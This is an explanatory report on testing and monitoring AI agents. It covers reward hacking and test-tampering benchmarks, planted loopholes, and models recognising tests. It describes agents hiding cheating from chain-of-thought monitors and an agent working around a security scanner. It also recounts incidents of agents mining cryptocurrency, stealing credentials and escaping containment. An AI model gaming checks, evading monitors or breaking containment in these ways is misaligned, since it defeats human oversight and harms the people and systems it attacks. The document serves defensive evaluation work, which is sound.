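Five attempts would almost certainly have exposed the fault in Claude Mythos 5, but somebody first had to think of the test. Listing everything an agent can change makes it easier to think of tests. The list is short for most tasks, although nobody could list every way to misuse the items on it.

### What the agent can write to

Atinafu and Cohen gave their agents a folder much like those in other small model-training tasks. It held a program that trains a model, a script that computes the score, a reference version of the score calculation, and data divided into training, validation and test sets. The table below adds a few items that real tasks usually include. For each item, the developer asks whether the score, the limits or the records depend on it, and whether the agent has to change it to do the work.

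| Item | What depends on it | Agent's access | Check outside the agent's reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training program | The trained model | Read and write | Train again from the submitted program and compare the results |
| Training data | The trained model | Read only | Compare the files with a stored copy |
| Validation answers | The score the agent sees | None | Compute this score in a separate process |
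| Test data | The final score | None | Keep it on another machine |
| Scoring script | Both scores | Read only, or none | Score with a clean copy |
| Installed software | Training, and perhaps scoring | Write, for training only | Give the scorer its own installation |
| Time and storage limits | Cost, and fair comparisons | None | Enforce them from the harness |
| Saved model | Both scores | Write | Copy only this file to the scorer |
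| Experiment log | The record of the run | Write its own notes | Have the harness log every command and result |
| Memory kept between runs | Later runs | None, unless the task needs it | Read it before the next run |

Read-only access doesn't protect test answers, because an agent can use them without changing them. In one of the *BAITBENCH* tasks, the data was random noise, so no model could legitimately beat a coin flip. The agents' instructions allowed them to use the public test answers only through the scorer. Prasad and colleagues found that agents often read the answers anyway and used them to choose between models.

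A developer can check these protections without waiting for an agent to misbehave. Atinafu and Cohen wrote scripts that changed the scorer and read the held-out data. Both attacks worked in every episode when the folder was unprotected. Scoring from a clean copy stopped only the tampering, and blocking access to the data stopped only the reading, so both protections were needed to stop both attacks. With real agents, protecting the scorer made the median run 25% to 31% longer, which seems an acceptable delay for a score that developers can trust.

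The agents in the same study never tried to read the held-out data. This is weak evidence of safety because the agents ran on two small, old models and the scripts had shown that reading the data would have worked every time.

Records of what an agent did need the same protection from tampering as its score. *Truthgate* (2026) checks coding agents against three records they can't edit: the results of tests run on a copy of the work after the agent has stopped, the operating system's count of network traffic, and a signed log of every tool call. An agent can still write a misleading summary, but the developer doesn't have to rely on it.

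### Finding what the list missed

An inventory covers only what somebody remembered to write down. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), a developer's report on training a language model, describes how preparing a coding task can leave behind files that reveal the solution. The developers found many exploit paths they had not seen during training and their usual clean-up didn't cover.

One way to find such gaps is to ask an agent to cheat. In *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments*, Zeng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) did this with 1,860 tasks from five benchmarks and confirmed at least one exploit in 22% of them. This figure measures how many tasks agents can exploit when told to, not how often they would do so unasked.

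They then automated the repairs. Their system first moves the scorer to a separate environment and copies over only the agent's output. One agent looks for a way to cheat, and another repairs the hole it finds. Before accepting a repair, the system checks that known honest solutions still pass and that a fresh agent can still solve the task. Then the search for ways to cheat starts again. The table shows how often Claude Opus 5 succeeded on 102 tasks. A weaker model had made the repairs.

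| Environment | Cheating, without hints | Cheating, able to read the scorer | Honest solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 69.9% | 99.3% | 93.1% |
| Separate scorer | 30.1% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| After repeated repairs | 12.1% | 63.1% | 91.2% |

The repairs helped a lot, but an agent that could read the scorer still succeeded more often than not. Hiding the scorer is therefore worthwhile, although uncertainty about a scorer gave OpenAI's agents a reason to look for it in July 2026. Zeng and colleagues also report that 201 of the 295 tasks that Opus 5 could originally exploit withstood three further attacks. Three attacks is a small number, since an exploit that works 30% of the time would fail all three times about a third of the time.

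The scorer needs testing too. Fu, Drabla and colleagues (2026), in *Incident-Arena*, built 20 tasks in which agents repair broken online services. They required each task to pass with a known good repair and fail with no repair, and they had other agents try to cheat on it. For a model-training task, a developer could submit a model of known accuracy and an untrained one. This takes a few minutes and would catch a scorer that passes everything.

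### Impossible tasks

The checks so far concern the environment. To learn how an agent behaves in it, a developer needs tests in which cheating is easy to recognise. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) provides programming tasks whose tests have been changed to contradict the written specification. In some tasks one test requires a wrong answer, and in others two tests require different answers for the same input. The agent is instructed to follow the specification and leave the tests alone, so it can pass only by cheating.

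GPT-5 was one of eight models from 2025 that were tested on tasks where one test had been changed to expect a wrong answer. It cheated on 76% of the tasks that involved repairing real software, but on only 2.9% of short contest problems. A developer who had used only the contest problems would have thought GPT-5 rarely cheated.

In *ImpossibleBench*, the models cheated more on tasks whose original versions were easy. In most other studies, agents cheat more on hard tasks because the difficulty makes honest work less attractive. But honest work never passes in *ImpossibleBench*, and an agent may need to understand the software fairly well to cheat.

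*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) measures what agents do when an honest solution exists but takes longer than a shortcut, which a low score on impossible tasks doesn't show. Its tasks include cleaning data, searching logs and speeding up programs. An agent can complete every step, or it can skip a check, use answers left in a nearby file or change the code that measures its work. Thirteen models took such shortcuts in 0% to 13.9% of attempts, depending on the model.

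Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 took no shortcuts on the original tasks. On harder versions with the same shortcuts available, they took them at rates of 1.8% and 1.2%. These increases are too small to prove anything about either model alone, but the rate rose for all 13 models.

Thaman also linked the steps into chains of up to seven. Cheating rose sharply at the fifth step, the first whose result the agent couldn't check. If that caused the rise, tests that use only short tasks with visible results will miss much of what happens in a long research run. Protecting the files and checking each step cut the overall cheating rate from 6.5% to 0.8% and barely changed how many tasks the agents completed.

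### Planted loopholes

Thaman's classifier had to infer from the logs whether an agent had cheated. It is simpler to plant a loophole and record when an agent uses it. In *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026) did this in 21 text games, including Wordle and Battleship. The agent could look through a set of files while it played. In some games the files contained the solution or revealed a bug in the rules, and in others they let the agent read or change its opponent's instructions.

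Twelve models used a planted loophole in 17.2% of runs on average, but the rate depended heavily on the loophole. GPT-5.4 never opened a hidden solution, but it exploited a bug in 28% of the runs that had one. GLM-5.1 read its opponent's instructions in 60% of runs and changed them in 5.7%.

The method counts only the use of planted loopholes, so the true rate may be higher. Some of the counted cases may also be innocent. The instructions didn't forbid looking at other files, and an agent might open one out of curiosity or trigger a bug by accident. Accidents are less likely to explain repeated use, and an agent that had used a loophole once nearly always used it again.

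*Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Roth, Bercovich and Efroni, 2026) extends the method to 89 realistic computing tasks. It adds a folder containing the solution and the tests, as if someone had left it there by mistake. The table shows how often five models opened these files under different instructions.

| Model | No warning | General warning about loopholes | Ban on reading this folder |
|---|---|---|---|
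| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 47.7% | 59.8% | 16.3% |
| GLM-5.2 | 44.9% | 25.0% | 4.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 34.5% | 15.9% | 0.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 30.7% | 17.4% | 0.0% |
| Kimi K3 | 22.7% | 11.8% | 0.0% |

The general warning is the realistic case, since a developer who knew about the folder would remove it. The rates without a warning are harder to interpret because a note in the folder explained what the files were for but didn't explicitly forbid opening them. In one run, Opus 5 told the user that it had read the solution and offered to redo the task without it. The benchmark counts this as a hack, but many developers would be satisfied with that response.

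Half of the agents that opened the files despite the general warning did so in the first quarter of the run. A short trial would therefore catch many cases, but not all, because some agents in the word games found the loophole only after several rounds.

### One low score says little about the next test

Roth, Bercovich and Efroni also ran four of these models on *ImpossibleBench* and on EvilGenie, another set of programming problems that agents can cheat on. All four cheated on 78% to 100% of the impossible tasks and on at most 2% of the EvilGenie problems. GLM-5.2 opened the planted files more often than the other three but cheated least on the impossible tasks. A developer could choose a benchmark that makes any of these models look honest or dishonest.

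*CheatBench* (2026) found the same unevenness in newer agents. Claude Opus 5.5 had the lowest overall cheating rate, 11.2%, and Grok 4.7 had the highest, 77.9%. Some agents that cheated rarely in one category cheated often in another. *CheatBench* also warns that explicitly banning cheating in a test may understate how often it happens in ordinary work, where people seldom think to ban it.

It makes sense to choose tests that resemble the planned run. For an agent that trains models, *BAITBENCH* is closer to the planned run than a word game is, and its results are discouraging. A rule against misleading shortcuts reduced the average rate of reward hacking only from 60.2% to 54.0%. Asking agents to judge the validity of each experiment as they logged it made no difference. Only the hidden test set reliably exposed the problem.

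### Letting the agent report a broken task

An agent given an impossible task and no way to report that it is impossible can only fail or cheat. The strictest instructions in *ImpossibleBench* told agents to stop and explain if they found a flawed test. On contest problems with contradictory tests, GPT-5 cheated 92% of the time under the loosest instructions and 1% under the strictest. On real software repairs, stricter instructions lowered its cheating rate only from 66% to 54%.

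The harness may explain part of the difference. In the software repairs, it showed the agent which tests had failed and made it continue for a fixed number of turns, whatever the agent said about the task, which may have limited the effect of an instruction to stop. When Zhong and colleagues let agents end the run by asking for human help, GPT-5's rate fell from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%. Claude Opus 4.1's rate changed much less.

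*Can escalation channels redirect reward hacking toward defect disclosure?* tested a tool for reporting faults to an independent authority, along with a written policy against reward hacking. Eight models worked on nine problems with faulty tests or scoring. *Dependency Fabrication in Repository Deployment Agents* (2026) summarises the results.

| What the agent had | Reward hacking |
|---|---|
| Neither | 23.6% |
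| A short instruction not to hack | 16.9% |
| The reporting tool | 15.0% |
| The written policy | 9.7% |
| The tool and the policy | 5.3% |

With both, six of the eight models stopped hacking entirely, and the agents completed about as many tasks as before. The tool also helped reveal which tasks were faulty, so the developer could repair them. However, with only nine problems, the exact percentages may not hold for other tasks.

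A developer can also ask the agent afterwards. When *Truthgate*'s tests caught Claude 5.5 models cheating on impossible tasks, every one admitted it when asked, but almost none had mentioned it unprompted. Asking takes almost no effort, so it is worth doing at the end of every run. Only an admission is useful evidence, though, because Claude Fable 5.2 has given convincing false accounts of its work.

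These experiments changed the agents' instructions and tools but not their training. If training gives 1 for a pass and 0 for everything else, an honest report gets the same reward as a failure, and the model learns nothing from making one. Rewarding every report would encourage agents to report good tasks that they might fail. If each report got 0.5, for example, an agent would do best to report any task it had less than an even chance of solving.

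A better scoring rule gives a score of 1 for solving a sound task or correctly reporting a broken one. An honest agent then does best by reporting a task only when it thinks the task is more likely to be broken than the agent is to solve it. The developer has to know which tasks are broken, and can by using pairs of original and impossible tasks. Undetected cheating still scores 1, so the developer also needs a protected scorer. A developer who trains on these pairs needs different ones for testing.

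A simple instruction can give agents a way to report that they can't complete a task. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (2026), 20,111 agents received a one-line rule to write "ABORT" and explain if they couldn't complete the task as specified. Agents counted as honest if they did this, or if they solved the problem properly and failed a faulty test.

### What no failures in 300 tests means

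Suppose an agent tampers with probability p in each run. The chance of seeing no tampering in n independent runs is (1 − p)^n. To find the highest rate that is still plausible at 95% confidence, we set this chance to 5% and solve for p:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is roughly 3/n.

| Runs with no tampering | Highest plausible rate | Cases this allows in 100,000 runs |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 26,000 |
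| 100 | 3.0% | 3,000 |
| 300 | 1.0% | 1,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 100 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 10 |

After 300 clean tests, the true rate could be zero, or it could be just under 1%, which would mean about 1,000 cases in 100,000 runs. Thaman's two scores of zero have the same limitation, as the paper's intervals include rates of up to 1.3%.

This calculation is optimistic because it assumes that the developer notices every case of tampering and that the runs are independent. If the developer's check misses a quarter of cases, the bound after 300 tests rises to 1.3%. If the developer repeats ten tasks 30 times each, and tampering depends mostly on the task, the 300 runs provide little more evidence than ten would. The agent might then tamper on up to about a quarter of similar tasks.

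Choosing tasks where cheating is likely helps more than adding runs. At the rates METR found for o3, a developer would need about 430 runs on general software tasks for a 95% chance of catching it cheating at least once, but only nine runs on AI research tasks.

### Forecasting rare behaviour

A count of failures doesn't show how close the other runs came to failing. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) use this information to predict behaviour at a larger scale. For each of several hundred requests, they estimate the probability that the model will respond with the unwanted behaviour, either by sampling many answers or, for a specific answer, by calculating its probability directly from the model. A request can have a 1 in 1,000 chance of producing the behaviour even if the model has never misbehaved in response to it.

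They then look at the riskiest requests. Let p(n) be the probability that only one request in n exceeds. For large n, they find that it roughly follows

−log p(n) = C × n^(−k),

where C and k are constants that they fit to the ten highest probabilities in the test. In the invented example below, each tenfold increase in n multiplies −log p by three-quarters.

| One request in | Probability of the behaviour | How the developer knows |
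|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.01% | Measured |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | Measured |
| 10,000 | 0.6% | Forecast |
| 100,000 | 2.1% | Forecast |

A developer who tested 1,000 requests once each would probably see nothing wrong. According to the forecast, the riskiest of 100,000 requests would probably produce the behaviour about once in 50 attempts.

Jones and colleagues tried this on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information. They used 900 requests to forecast the riskiest of 90,000 and came within a factor of ten in 86% of cases. They also gave a model up to 100,000 different sets of background instructions and asked it multiple-choice questions about seeking power or avoiding shutdown. Their forecasts of the highest probability of an unwanted answer were off by 0.05 on average. The average error was 0.14 when no instructions in the test had made the unwanted answer more likely than not,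 which is when a developer most needs a forecast.

A forecast with a margin of a factor of ten is imprecise, but it is far better than taking zero failures to mean zero risk. The forecasts depend on the test requests being the same kind as the later ones, and the study's forecasts never went beyond about 1,000 times the number of requests tested. They can also vary a lot depending on which requests are tested, because they rest on only ten probabilities.

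The method is harder to use for research agents. Estimating one probability by sampling could take 100 complete runs of the same task, so 100 tasks that last ten hours each would take 100,000 hours of running time. A developer could instead save a run just before a tempting decision and sample only the next few steps, but this covers only decisions that somebody already thought were tempting. Testing agents one at a time also can't measure how communication changes their behaviour. After one of OpenAI's agents set up a message board, the others became more likely to misbehave.

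### Models that recognise tests

All these methods assume that an agent behaves the same way in a test as in real work. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) showed 746 records of conversations and coding sessions to 12 models and asked which came from tests and which from real use. Given one record of each kind, the weakest models rated the test record as more test-like 76% of the time, and the best, Claude Opus 4.6, did so 89% of the time. In each of the OpenAI, Anthropic and Google families, the newest model did best.

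These figures measure what models can do when asked, not whether a model considers if it is in a test during its work or acts on the answer. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) found that models very rarely wrote that they might be in a test, but a model can recognise a test without writing so. Researchers have studied this with a model trained to add a harmless kind of label to its code in tests but not in real use, so the labels can reveal that it has recognised a test. According to *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026), they have identified cases where the model adds the labels without saying that it has noticed a test.

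Evidence on whether recognising a test changes a model's behaviour is mixed. The same paper cites one study in which adding or removing thoughts about being tested changed how often models acted covertly, and another in which such edits had at most a small effect on open models' answers. A model that recognises a test might behave better because it thinks somebody is watching, or worse because it thinks nothing in the test is real.

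Developers can make tests harder to recognise. Fu and colleagues removed formatting and machine-sounding phrases from their instructions, and told the agent only what it needed to know. Tasks taken from real work should help too. But models are getting better at spotting tests, so it is safer to measure how much recognising a test changes their behaviour than to assume it no longer does. Developers can do this by running the same task with and without a sentence saying that it is a test. In one situation that peralice compared, running only the version labelled as a test would have missed about four-fifths of Fable 5.2's cheating.

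## Monitoring running agents and deciding when to stop them

Developers can also watch an agent while it works. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) lists monitoring during training and internal use separately from testing. If models can recognise tests, monitoring has the advantage that the agent is doing real work, so nobody has to make a test look real. Monitoring can also limit the damage from a bad run, but only if somebody acts on the warning. On June 27, 2026, OpenAI's staff received a good warning and traced it to the right evaluation, but they let the evaluation continue.

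### Four sources of warning

The table lists four things a developer can watch and what each is likely to miss.

| Source | What it can reveal | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Written reasoning and actions | A plan to cheat, sometimes before the agent carries it out | Plans the agent doesn't write down, and false accounts of its work |
| Code changes | An edited test, a longer time limit, stored answers | The reason for the change, and anything done without changing code |
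| Computer and network activity | Forbidden connections, misused credentials, unexplained use of processors | Cheating that needs only permitted files and tools |
| Visible and held-out scores | A gain that doesn't carry over to new data | How the agent got the gain, and misconduct that doesn't affect the score |

None of these methods would have worked in every case so far. Comparing two versions of a file was enough to reveal The AI Scientist's longer time limit, but it would reveal little about what Irregular's agent did to a model's weights. The *SpecBench* compiler that stored the expected answers needed no forbidden connection, so a firewall would not have detected it. OpenAI's agents attacked other computers in July without improving their scores, so comparing scores would have missed the attacks.

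Even a source that covers the problem can mislead. Wang and colleagues' auditor missed some tampering in code changes and flagged some harmless edits, and a gap between visible and hidden test scores can arise by chance. Suppose a program would pass 80% of all possible tests of a certain kind, and the developer uses 100 visible tests and 100 hidden ones. Even without cheating, the two scores will often differ by several points, and only a gap of more than about 11 points would be unusual at the 95% level. With 1,000 tests in each set, that threshold falls to about 3.5 points. Some real gap is also normal without cheating, because an agent can repair only the failures it sees. A large gap is therefore a reason to read the run's records before deciding that the agent cheated.

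### How a firewall exposed ROME's behaviour

*Let It Flow* (2025) describes how a team at Alibaba built ROME, an open-source agent for software tasks. The team trained it on more than a million recorded runs and used reinforcement learning in the last stage. Each task ran in its own sandbox, and rules set which network addresses the agent could reach.

Alibaba Cloud's firewall detected security violations coming from the training servers. Some of the traffic was probing the company's internal network, and some looked like cryptocurrency mining. The team at first suspected a badly configured network or an outside attacker, much as OpenAI's staff treated the July 5 alert as an ordinary break-in. But the violations kept returning at irregular times, in several runs.

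The team then compared the times of the firewall alerts with its training records. The suspicious traffic consistently occurred during episodes when the agent was using tools and running code, and the team found in the model's logs that the agent had started the actions responsible. In one case it had opened a remote-access connection to a computer outside the company. It had also mined cryptocurrency on graphics processors meant for training. The task prompts contained no instructions to do any of this, and the agent didn't need to do it to complete the tasks.

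The team notes that its first signal came from the firewall, not the training curves. The firewall caught the mining because the traffic broke a network rule, whatever the agent's reasons. Mining that doesn't affect the reward won't show up in a graph of rewards, and a reviewer who reads only the agent's finished code might miss it too.

This is good evidence that the agent did these things, but weaker evidence that training taught it to. *Let It Flow* attributes the behaviour to reinforcement learning and calls it an "instrumental side effect", but does not compare how often it occurred before and after that training. A scorer for software tasks seems unlikely to reward mining. The team rules out only the prompts as a source, so the agent may have got the idea from text it had learned earlier or from a file it read during a task. OpenAI's later analysis is stronger on this point because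 it measured how often agents probed their environment during training, and the rate rose.

The investigation also depended on records that a developer could easily fail to keep. The team could match an alert to an episode because both had timestamps and somebody had saved the agent's tool calls. OpenAI reports that many workloads in its research environment shared the same login for the software service that the agents took over, which makes it harder to tell from the service's own records which run did what.

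Alibaba's team then searched its logs for similar problems and built training tasks that contained hidden temptations, such as a chance to alter protected system files. It paired these tasks with examples of agents completing the work safely.

### Reading an agent's reasoning

A firewall can detect a connection only when the agent attempts it. The agent's written reasoning may reveal the plan sooner and explain it. In July 2026, some of OpenAI's agents tried to mislead the automated scorer about how they had got their answers. OpenAI said they were "highly explicit" about this in their reasoning, so a monitor that read their reasoning would have had much better evidence than one that saw only the final answers.

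Models aren't very good at choosing what to leave out of their reasoning, which OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* treats as reassuring because it makes it hard for a model to keep a plan out of its reasoning. But reasoning can be incomplete or wrong even when a model isn't trying to hide anything. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) mentions research, including some by Anthropic, in which models' written reasoning didn't always reflect their real motives. A clean transcript is therefore much weaker evidence that an agent is behaving well than an incriminating transcript is that it's misbehaving.

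Developers can also make an agent's reasoning unreliable as a warning sign by training on it. In 2025, OpenAI researchers reported that a model given an agent's reasoning caught more cheating than one given only its actions. They then tried penalising the agent during training whenever its reasoning revealed a plan to cheat. Most of the cheating continued, but the agent stopped mentioning it in its reasoning, so the monitor could no longer detect it.

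The penalty changed the measured target from "pass the tests" to "pass the tests without writing anything suspicious". An agent can do this by becoming honest or by leaving out the incriminating sentences, and it earns the same reward either way.

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, told Fortune that the company had designed its training to minimise the chance of models learning to hide their intentions in this way. That is harder now that OpenAI is also using more reward models to discourage deception and cheating during training. If those reward models are given the agents' reasoning to score, training could teach agents to hide it. Penalising only the actions is safer, though an agent may still come to favour misconduct that the penalty misses. It would be sensible to keep at least one monitor whose results never affect the reward, for the same reason that developers keep some tests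 hidden.

Monitors also need to read more than one action at a time. Many safety controls allow or block each action separately, and OpenAI argues that this no longer works for agents that run for hours, days or weeks. In one example, a long-running model tried to recover other systems' private solutions from the servers that ran an evaluation. A security scanner blocked the first attempt, and the model looked for a way around the block. Any one of the later steps could easily seem harmless alone, but the whole sequence makes the purpose clear. When OpenAI replayed earlier activity, monitoring that considered whole runs caught considerably more and missed only low-severity cases.

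None of this helps with runs that nobody monitors. According to OpenAI, its monitors covered most internal coding work before July but not the evaluations that led to the attack.

### Why most alerts can be false

Suppose a company monitors 100,000 runs, and the agent misbehaves in 0.1% of them. The monitor catches 90% of the runs in which the agent misbehaves and wrongly flags 1% of the rest.

The monitor catches 90 of the 100 bad runs and wrongly flags 999 of the 99,900 honest ones. Only about 8% of its 1,089 alerts are real, so staff who dismissed every alert would be right about 92% of the time.

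A second check can help. Suppose it catches 90% of the misconduct it examines, wrongly confirms 5% of the false alarms, and makes its mistakes independently of the first monitor. The table compares three ways of using the two checks.

| When staff receive an alert | Bad runs caught | Bad runs missed | False alerts | Share of alerts that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The first monitor flags the run | 90 | 10 | 999 | 8% |
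| Both flag it | 81 | 19 | 50 | 62% |
| Either flags it | 99 | 1 | 5,944 | 2% |

Requiring both monitors to agree raises the share of useful alerts from a minority to a majority. At half an hour per alert, it also cuts review time from about 545 hours to 65. But it misses nearly twice as many bad runs. That may be acceptable for stored test answers, which a hidden test might catch later, but not for an attack on another company. A developer might reasonably require agreement for stored answers and act on an alert from either monitor for attacks.

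This result depends heavily on the two monitors making independent errors. If both are language models reading the same transcript, the same odd but innocent behaviour may cause a false alarm in both. If the second check rejects only half of the false alarms, the 81 real alerts come with about 500 false ones, and only 14% of alerts are real. A firewall record or a hidden test is a better second check than another model reading the same transcript, because it is less likely to fail for the same reason as the first.

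A monitor that wastes people's time with false alerts on easy work can still be useful on harder work. If agents misbehave in 10% of runs, as they might on very hard tasks, the first monitor alone raises 9,000 real alerts and 900 false ones, so ten out of eleven alerts would be real.

OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes a staged monitoring system with four automated layers. Detectors first inspect the model's internal activity, followed by a reviewing model, an investigative agent and a further automated investigation. People then respond. Most runs never reach the later layers, which saves a lot of computing power.

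The detectors in the first layer run on every token (a word or piece of a word) that the model produces, so even a tiny error rate adds up. If a detector wrongly flagged one token in a million, independently each time, it would flag almost 10% of honest runs that were 100,000 tokens long. Later layers can remove those false alarms, but they can't recover misconduct that the first layer misses. Four independent layers that each catch 90% of the misconduct that reaches them would together catch only 66%, so the early layers should err toward flagging too much.

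Tripwires avoid most of this trouble. They are decoys that an agent has no legitimate reason to touch, such as a login that belongs to nobody, and OpenAI is adding them. Honest work would almost never set one off, so an alert would nearly always deserve attention. But a tripwire detects only agents that happen to find it, and would miss one that stores test answers in its own code.

### From an alert to a pause

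A lot can happen while people investigate an alert, as it did after the July 19 alert that finally led OpenAI to stop ExploitGym. The times come from OpenAI's published timeline.

| Time on July 19 (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:03 | A security tool flagged unusual use of accounts |
| 14:43 | Agents stole further credentials and used them to read 956 stored secrets |
| 15:59 | Agents took control of an underlying server |
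| 16:50 | An agent took over part of the test environment |
| 17:37 | Staff began stopping the ExploitGym runs |

The response took more than five and a half hours. The secrets the agents read included credentials for the monitoring tool that had raised the alert.

A month later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) set out new rules. The company aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes after its monitoring detects something concerning. If the monitoring system finds a likely violation of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams, who then have 30 minutes to establish conclusively that the alert is false. If they can't, the company expects them to pause the activity.

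On June 27, staff decided that they didn't have to stop the evaluation. Under the new rule, they would have needed grounds to let it continue. They could hardly have called the alert false, because they had already confirmed that agents were using a message board and moving through the network. OpenAI is also writing a list of behaviours that staff must escalate, including attempts to get around boundaries and unauthorised coordination between runs, both of which occurred in June.

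The rule has a possible loophole, because "false positive" could mean either that the behaviour didn't happen or that it happened but was harmless. ExploitGym asks agents to attack software, so tired staff at night could persuade themselves that an attack on the wrong target was part of the test. The rule is much stronger under the first meaning, and OpenAI should say which one it intends.

A deadline also doesn't help if staff don't know which runs to pause. The alert on July 19 concerned accounts, and staff connected it to ExploitGym only later. If they had known at once which runs were responsible, a pause within an hour would have come before the agents read the secrets. A monitor that reads an agent's reasoning makes the run easier to identify, because the reasoning is already linked to it.

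Whether pausing by default makes sense depends on how often severe alerts are real. Let p be the chance that an alert is real, H the harm that a pause would prevent, and C the cost of pausing an honest run. Pausing is worthwhile when

pH > (1 − p)C.

With the first monitor alone, p is about 8%, so pausing is worthwhile only if the harm is at least 11 times the loss from pausing. When both monitors agree, p is 62%, and pausing is worthwhile even if the harm is only two-thirds of that loss. A company that wants its staff to obey a pause rule therefore needs to keep severe alerts accurate. Otherwise staff will interrupt legitimate work so often that they start looking for reasons not to pause.

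At first, OpenAI required this monitoring whenever models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol used tools in reinforcement learning or evaluations. For Astra, a more capable model, the requirement covered every use of tools. It didn't cover models less capable than Sol, although several experiments have shown small models learning to cheat and passing the habit on to stronger ones.

### Stopping a run and restarting it

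A company with many copies of a model needs to know where they all are before it can stop them. OpenAI had blocked new runs of the July evaluation, ExploitGym, by July 20, but it did not stop all training and use of the internal model responsible for most of the attack until July 25. On July 29 it found and shut down one more saved version from the same family.

The August rules didn't prevent another escape. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that on September 20 an internal research model got out of a restricted training environment through a gap in its network filtering, and that OpenAI's means of shutting it down failed. A rule requiring staff to pause a run is of little use if the shutdown mechanism doesn't work, and a company can test that mechanism in a drill.

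OpenAI has since built Control Room, a central stopping system connected to every research job in which a model produces output. OpenAI's *Control Room* says that the system halts output within 35 seconds of a decision to pause or stop a job. OpenAI designed it to keep working when other systems fail, and to stop the models if it goes down itself. The second feature is probably more important, because an outage then interrupts the work and somebody will repair the system quickly.

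The switch takes 35 seconds, counted from when somebody decides to stop the run. Before that, the system may take 30 minutes to issue an alert and staff may take another 30 to investigate it, so the switch accounts for only about 1% of the longest expected delay. In one of the July attacks, Hugging Face's servers returned confidential data three minutes after the agents uploaded the file that exposed it. Staff who followed the rules perfectly could not have interrupted that step, but they could have stopped the agents days earlier, when the agents were still leaving messages for one another.

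Faster decisions would have to be automatic. OpenAI says it is working on ending evaluations automatically if staff don't answer a page promptly, and that its eventual goal for severe problems is fully autonomous shutdown. The alert arithmetic also applies to automatic actions. A mistaken automatic pause does little harm if staff can undo it, so it could be triggered by fairly weak evidence. Automatically deleting a run's work should require much stronger evidence.

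OpenAI's November 18 update, *Managing frontier AI risk*, describes further changes. After the September escape, OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until October 1. It now trains frontier models without live internet access and has its strongest models continually test the containment. Each model also needs one review before it moves from research to staff use and another before release. With these measures, less depends on a person making the right decision in half an hour.

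Companies have said much less about when a paused run may start again. *OpenAI has already ended an internal pause*, a post on the AI Alignment Forum, reports that a search for published conditions turned up neither numbers nor a solid framework. It criticises companies for usually promising to resume when they have reduced the risk to "an acceptable level" without defining that level. The main exception it reports is the security of model weights, for which the research organisation RAND has defined five levels.

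The post also describes a proposal by Alaga and Schuett to make the standard for resuming a run stricter than the one for pausing it. This would prevent a company from pausing, making a minor repair and resuming at almost the same level of risk. OpenAI's experience in July is a good argument for the stricter standard, since the agents were back on the internet a day after the company repaired the flaws it knew about and resumed its evaluations.

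OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September, says that companies should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally this would be a safety case, an evidence-based argument that the risk is acceptable, like those used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI calls this an aspiration and admits that such arguments are harder to make about AI models. For a paused run, a useful minimum would be to repeat the conditions that caused the alert and show that the agent now behaves differently.

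### Would current monitors have caught the July attack?

OpenAI says that the reasoning monitors it was using in August would have paged its security team more than a day before agents breached Hugging Face. If this is right, the company already had most of the technology it needed but failed to apply it to the right runs.

The estimate is plausible because a monitor had several days and a great deal of text to search. Agents regained internet access on July 8, just over three days before they first extracted confidential data from Hugging Face. They wrote openly about what they were doing, and hundreds of them eventually took part.

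The message board was an easy test for monitoring because more than 50 agents joined it within a few hours of the first message. A monitor with only a 10% chance of catching each agent, independently, would have had a 99.5% chance of flagging at least one of them, but it would miss a single misbehaving agent 90% of the time. The estimate is therefore little evidence of how well OpenAI would detect one agent that edits its own scorer.

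The estimate is also weaker because it may rely on hindsight. OpenAI writes that, for its review of past runs, it improved its monitor's ability to detect "the types of behavior that occurred in the incident". It doesn't say how much of that improvement is in the monitors used for the estimate. If those monitors include it, OpenAI tested them on the same incident it had used to tune them, and they would probably do worse on a new kind of incident.

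OpenAI also doesn't report how many false alerts the monitors would have raised that week. A monitor that flagged every ExploitGym run would have caught the attack in time, but it would have been useless because the test is supposed to involve hacking. Outsiders can't judge the claim without knowing how many other alerts staff would have received and whether the alert about this attack would have counted as severe.

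Staff had already received a relevant alert on June 27, so the pause rule has improved OpenAI's position since then as much as the monitors have.

A fairer test would finalise the monitor before trying it on incidents that its developers hadn't seen. OpenAI's October account lists tests on recorded incidents and simulated attacks, audits of current activity, and attempts by testers to defeat the system. Cases from other companies would be particularly useful, because OpenAI couldn't have tuned its monitors to them in advance. OpenAI could also supply cases for other companies to test their monitors on. It has had a process for disclosing misbehaviour by its models since September, and its *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* came with six reports from the previous six months.

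Outside assessors may also help. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced that Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce would work inside the company to evaluate its models and safeguards, including its monitoring. If they can measure false alarms and missed cases on current runs, their figures will be much more useful than a reconstruction of what happened in July.

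### What monitoring costs

OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of the model output it covers, though this varies a lot between kinds of work. The overhead across all of OpenAI's model output is unknown because, as The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* points out, the company hasn't said what share it monitors. If the share were 30%, monitoring would add 6% to the total computing cost of that output. The estimate leaves out the time of the people who answer the alerts and the cost of interrupted work.

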